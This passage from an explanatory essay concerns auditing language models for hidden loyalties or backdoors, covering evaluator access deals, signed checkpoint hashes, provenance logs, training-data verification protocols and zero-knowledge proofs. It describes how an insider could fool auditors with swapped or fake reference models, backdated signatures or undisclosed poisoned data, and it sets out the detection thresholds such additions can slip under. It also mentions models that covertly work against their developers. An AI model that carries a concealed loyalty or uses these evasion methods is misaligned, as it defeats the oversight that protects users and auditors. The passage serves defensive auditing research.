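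The Decoder lists Illinois's SB 315 with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as transparency bills that Anthropic supported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now considers such bills insufficient and wants the law to require qualified third parties to test models. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems and automated AI research. He does not list hidden loyalties separately, although a test for loss of control might find one.

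#### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that AI companies admit outside evaluators to work alongside their staff, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI then signed a White House accord. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the signatories committed to independent external auditors, but that the arrangement is voluntary and companies still have considerable control over what outsiders see. A promise to admit an auditor is of limited use in a loyalty audit until someone specifies which materials the auditor can examine.

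OpenAI had already tried a small version that summer. Two researchers from safety nonprofits, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks examining its internal monitoring system. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, staff accompanied the researchers on site, where they worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed.

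Anthropic's agreement with METR goes further. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public, as UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* also notes.

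Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain off limits. Excluding customer data could leave a gap in a data search if a developer used customers' conversations in post-training. Excluding the architecture could rule out direct work with the weights, because the size and arrangement of the weight matrices reveal much of the architecture. Auditors could still use methods that compare output probabilities.

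The most specific terms come from OpenAI, which signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying it will provide resources including model checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data, according to the needs of each evaluation. Apollo, with a team of six at OpenAI for four months, is to receive "selected" models and checkpoints and "relevant" training data.

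With these materials, an auditor could compare checkpoints and search for poisoned examples. But if OpenAI selects them, it could leave out the checkpoint or dataset that matters, whether by mistake or on purpose. Apollo's task also differs slightly from a loyalty audit. It will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and a loyalty that a senior executive ordered might not fit that description. thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

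An evaluator who hopes for more business from a developer has a reason not to press for a missing checkpoint. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, although the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued against this kind of commercial tie.

### When the developer or an insider is the suspect

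Access arrangements work best when the developer wants the auditor to succeed. Banerjee and Aarne consider employees moderately likely attackers and single out executives for scrutiny. A junior engineer may have direct access to data and weights, but an executive can often override security controls, justify unusual access as a business need, and influence the internal review.

An insider could deceive an auditor by removing the poisoned documents from the data, or by supplying a clean model in place of the one customers use. A subtler trick is to supply a false reference model. Suppose the real base model computes (2, 1, 0) on some text and the suspect model computes (2, 1, 3), where the 3 represents the loyalty. The insider fine-tunes a copy of the base model until it also computes (2, 1, 3), and hands it over as the original. The auditor subtracts one result from the other, gets (0, 0,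 0), and concludes that post-training added nothing.

#### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single bit of the file produces a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. A developer can compute a checkpoint's hash when saving it and sign the hash with a secret key. An auditor who later receives the file computes its hash again and compares the result with the signed hash. The false base model would fail this test if the developer had signed the real model's hash when training finished.

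Banerjee and Aarne recommend signed checkpoints mainly as a defence against someone replacing a legitimate model with a poisoned one. They also want developers to check regularly that the model they are serving matches the hash of the approved version, preferably through a hardware-enforced channel. Each release should, in their view, require authorisation from several people. Hash checks are much harder during training, because the weights change at every step and there is no fixed hash to compare them with.

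A matching hash shows that nobody has changed the file since the developer signed it, but not that the file was clean at that time. If an engineer planted a loyalty at step 60,000 and the developer signed a checkpoint at step 70,000, the signature would be valid but the reference would contain the loyalty.

The signature is also only as trustworthy as the people who control the key and the record. An executive who could use the key might sign a false checkpoint and backdate it. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) suggests recording the hashes of training datasets in an append-only log before training starts. If an outside body kept copies of the log, nobody at the company could quietly replace an entry. If someone later removed poisoned documents from a dataset, its hash would no longer match the logged one, which would expose the change.

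#### Keeping a record of the whole run

A provenance log records how a model was made. In the fullest version that Banerjee and Aarne describe, the developer stores the weights before and after every training step, along with the gradients, settings, random seeds and batch of data. An auditor could then look for the step at which a loyalty appeared.

Storage makes this impractical. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. Saving them at each of 100,000 steps would take 14 petabytes, not counting gradients. Saving them every 1,000 steps would take only 14 terabytes, but would leave gaps between checkpoints long enough to hide many changes. Banerjee and Aarne call for research into a version that scales.

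The records about data are much smaller. They include the origin of synthetic examples, the source and date of each web page, and every filter or edit the developer applied. Banerjee and Aarne suggest storing datasets on drives that can't be overwritten and requiring more than one person to approve changes. They acknowledge that many of their security measures would slow down a developer's staff, which discourages companies from adopting them.

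### Checking that the data produced the weights

Logging a dataset proves that it existed, but a dishonest developer could log clean data and train on something else. Repeating the whole training run to check would cost as much as the original run, and small differences in how hardware performs the calculations would still prevent an exact match.

An earlier idea, proof-of-learning, was to repeat only parts of the training run. As *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) explains, the developer supplies a series of checkpoints and a list of the data used between them, and the verifier repeats the training for some of the intervals to see whether it leads to the next checkpoint. The method was designed to prove who had trained a model, so it only had to defeat impostors who spent less on computing than the real owner. It may not defeat a developer hiding a loyalty, who might be willing to spend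 more.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set out a stricter protocol for this case. It works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer hashes every document, joins the hashes together with a small random number, and hashes the result. This gives a seed that determines both the model's initial weights and the order of the data. The last documents in that order are kept out of training for use in later tests.
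2. The developer trains the model and saves checkpoints at regular intervals. The data, code, settings and checkpoints form the training transcript.
3. The auditor recalculates the seed from the data and checks that it produces the initial weights and data order in the transcript.
4. The auditor tests whether each checkpoint shows signs of having just learned the documents listed for the preceding interval.
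5. The auditor measures how far the weights moved in each interval, retrains any that look suspicious, and compares the results with the reported checkpoints.

The seed makes it difficult to invent a false training history for the model. If the developer deleted one poisoned document from the transcript, the seed would change, and the documents would no longer be in the order used in training.

The fourth step relies on a pattern that Choi and colleagues found in language models, which briefly remember recent training documents better than other text. They measure this as

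M(d, W) = average loss on held-out documents − loss on document d

where W is a checkpoint's weights. Suppose the average held-out loss is 3.00 at two successive checkpoints, while the loss on a listed document falls from 2.95 to 2.80. Its memorisation score rises from 0.05 to 0.20. A rise of this kind across many listed documents suggests that the model really trained on them at that point.

The same scores help the auditor estimate how many listed documents the developer skipped. The auditor finds the rise that only 10 per cent of held-out documents fall below, then measures the share of listed documents that also fall below it. If that share is 4 per cent, the developer skipped at most about 4/10, or 40 per cent, of the listed documents. This estimate matters because someone could skip a few listed documents and train on hidden ones instead, keeping the total amount of training normal.

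The error in the retraining test is the distance between the reported checkpoint and the auditor's version, divided by the average distance the two moved from the previous checkpoint. If both moved 10 units and finished 1 unit apart, the error is 0.1. To decide whether that is too large, the auditor needs to know how much repeated runs of the same training differ.

#### Costs and failures

Choi and colleagues tested the protocol mainly on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens in 18 intervals. In one attack, they joined the early checkpoints of one run to the later checkpoints of another, as a developer might do to hide the data used early in the second run. The weights jumped sharply at the join, and the later model showed no sign of having memorised the documents listed before the join. When they smoothed the jump with checkpoints made by averaging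 the two models in different proportions, those checkpoints failed the memorisation test.

With 1 per cent of the documents, the new tests use about 1.3 per cent as much computing as the original training. Retraining one interval out of 18 would add about 5.6 per cent of the original computing. For a training run that cost $100 million, the tests would cost about $1.3 million and retraining one interval about $5.6 million. The auditor also needs hardware that can reproduce the developer's training.

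For a loyalty audit, the main weakness is that the auditor can't test for memory of documents that aren't on the list. The memorisation test missed every case in which Choi and colleagues added undisclosed data. Retraining and checks for unusually large weight changes did reveal the additions, but the smallest addition tested made up 5 per cent of an interval, or about 25 million tokens. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contain about 290,000 tokens, roughly 85 times fewer. Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors or other small additions. A slight direct change to the weights could also go undetected.

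The protocol isn't suitable for reinforcement learning, a common part of post-training, because the model learns from its own attempts at a task and the developer doesn't know that data in advance. An auditor also can't apply the protocol in full to an existing model unless the developer happened to choose the seed in the required way. The memorisation test is more flexible, and Choi and colleagues ran it on Pythia models, whose makers had published the exact order of the data.

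The protocol is still useful against larger deceptions. A developer who planted a loyalty with millions of poisoned conversations would have to list them, where a search might find them, or hide them and risk detection. A verified transcript would also help an auditor choose a reference model from before the first known poisoned document. But it would not show that the listed data was harmless, so the auditor would still have to search it.

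#### Proofs that keep the data secret

The protocol requires the developer to show the auditor its data, code and weights. Choi and colleagues suggest reducing this exposure by giving the auditor only hashes and supplying the files on an isolated computer that both sides trust. They also suggest arranging the hashes in a Merkle tree, in which pairs of hashes are combined repeatedly until one remains. The auditor can then check that each document in a sample belongs to the logged dataset without seeing the rest of the dataset. Each check takes about 21 hashes for a post-training set of 1.7 million documents. An insider who chose the sample could still leave out the poisoned documents, so the auditor should choose it at random.

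Later work uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) aims to use them to tie a fine-tuned model to declared data and rules. *ZKPROV* (2025) links a model's responses to an authorised dataset while keeping the data and the model's internals secret, and avoids the computation needed to prove every training step.

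A proof of which data a model was trained on could reassure a hospital that the model had learned from approved medical records. It would be less helpful to an auditor who suspects whoever approved the data, because the proof can be correct even if the dataset is poisoned. Someone would still have to search the data, perhaps inside a secure enclave that first checked the data's hash against the public log. This combination of proof and search does not appear to have been tried in a loyalty audit.

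### If the developer still refuses

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company withholds access without good reason, as financial auditors may do. It also recommends a fair process for settling disputes. In an audit for hidden loyalties, the auditor could do this without assuming guilt, by refusing to give any assurance about the period of training that the missing checkpoint or data would have covered.

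Employees may provide information that the company withholds. The same paper suggests protected channels for whistleblowers and rewards for those who report concealed information. An engineer who remembers an unexplained dataset could save an auditor months of searching, but if one person inserted the loyalty alone, other employees might not know about it.

A customer can also act without waiting for the developer. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy models from several companies and use them to check one another's work. They also recommend monitoring a model in use and restricting what it can do, since nobody may ever be certain it has no hidden loyalty. For example, a procurement office could have a second company's model review each recommendation and require a person to approve any large contract. These checks would make a hidden loyalty less useful to the principal, though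 they wouldn't identify who the principal is.
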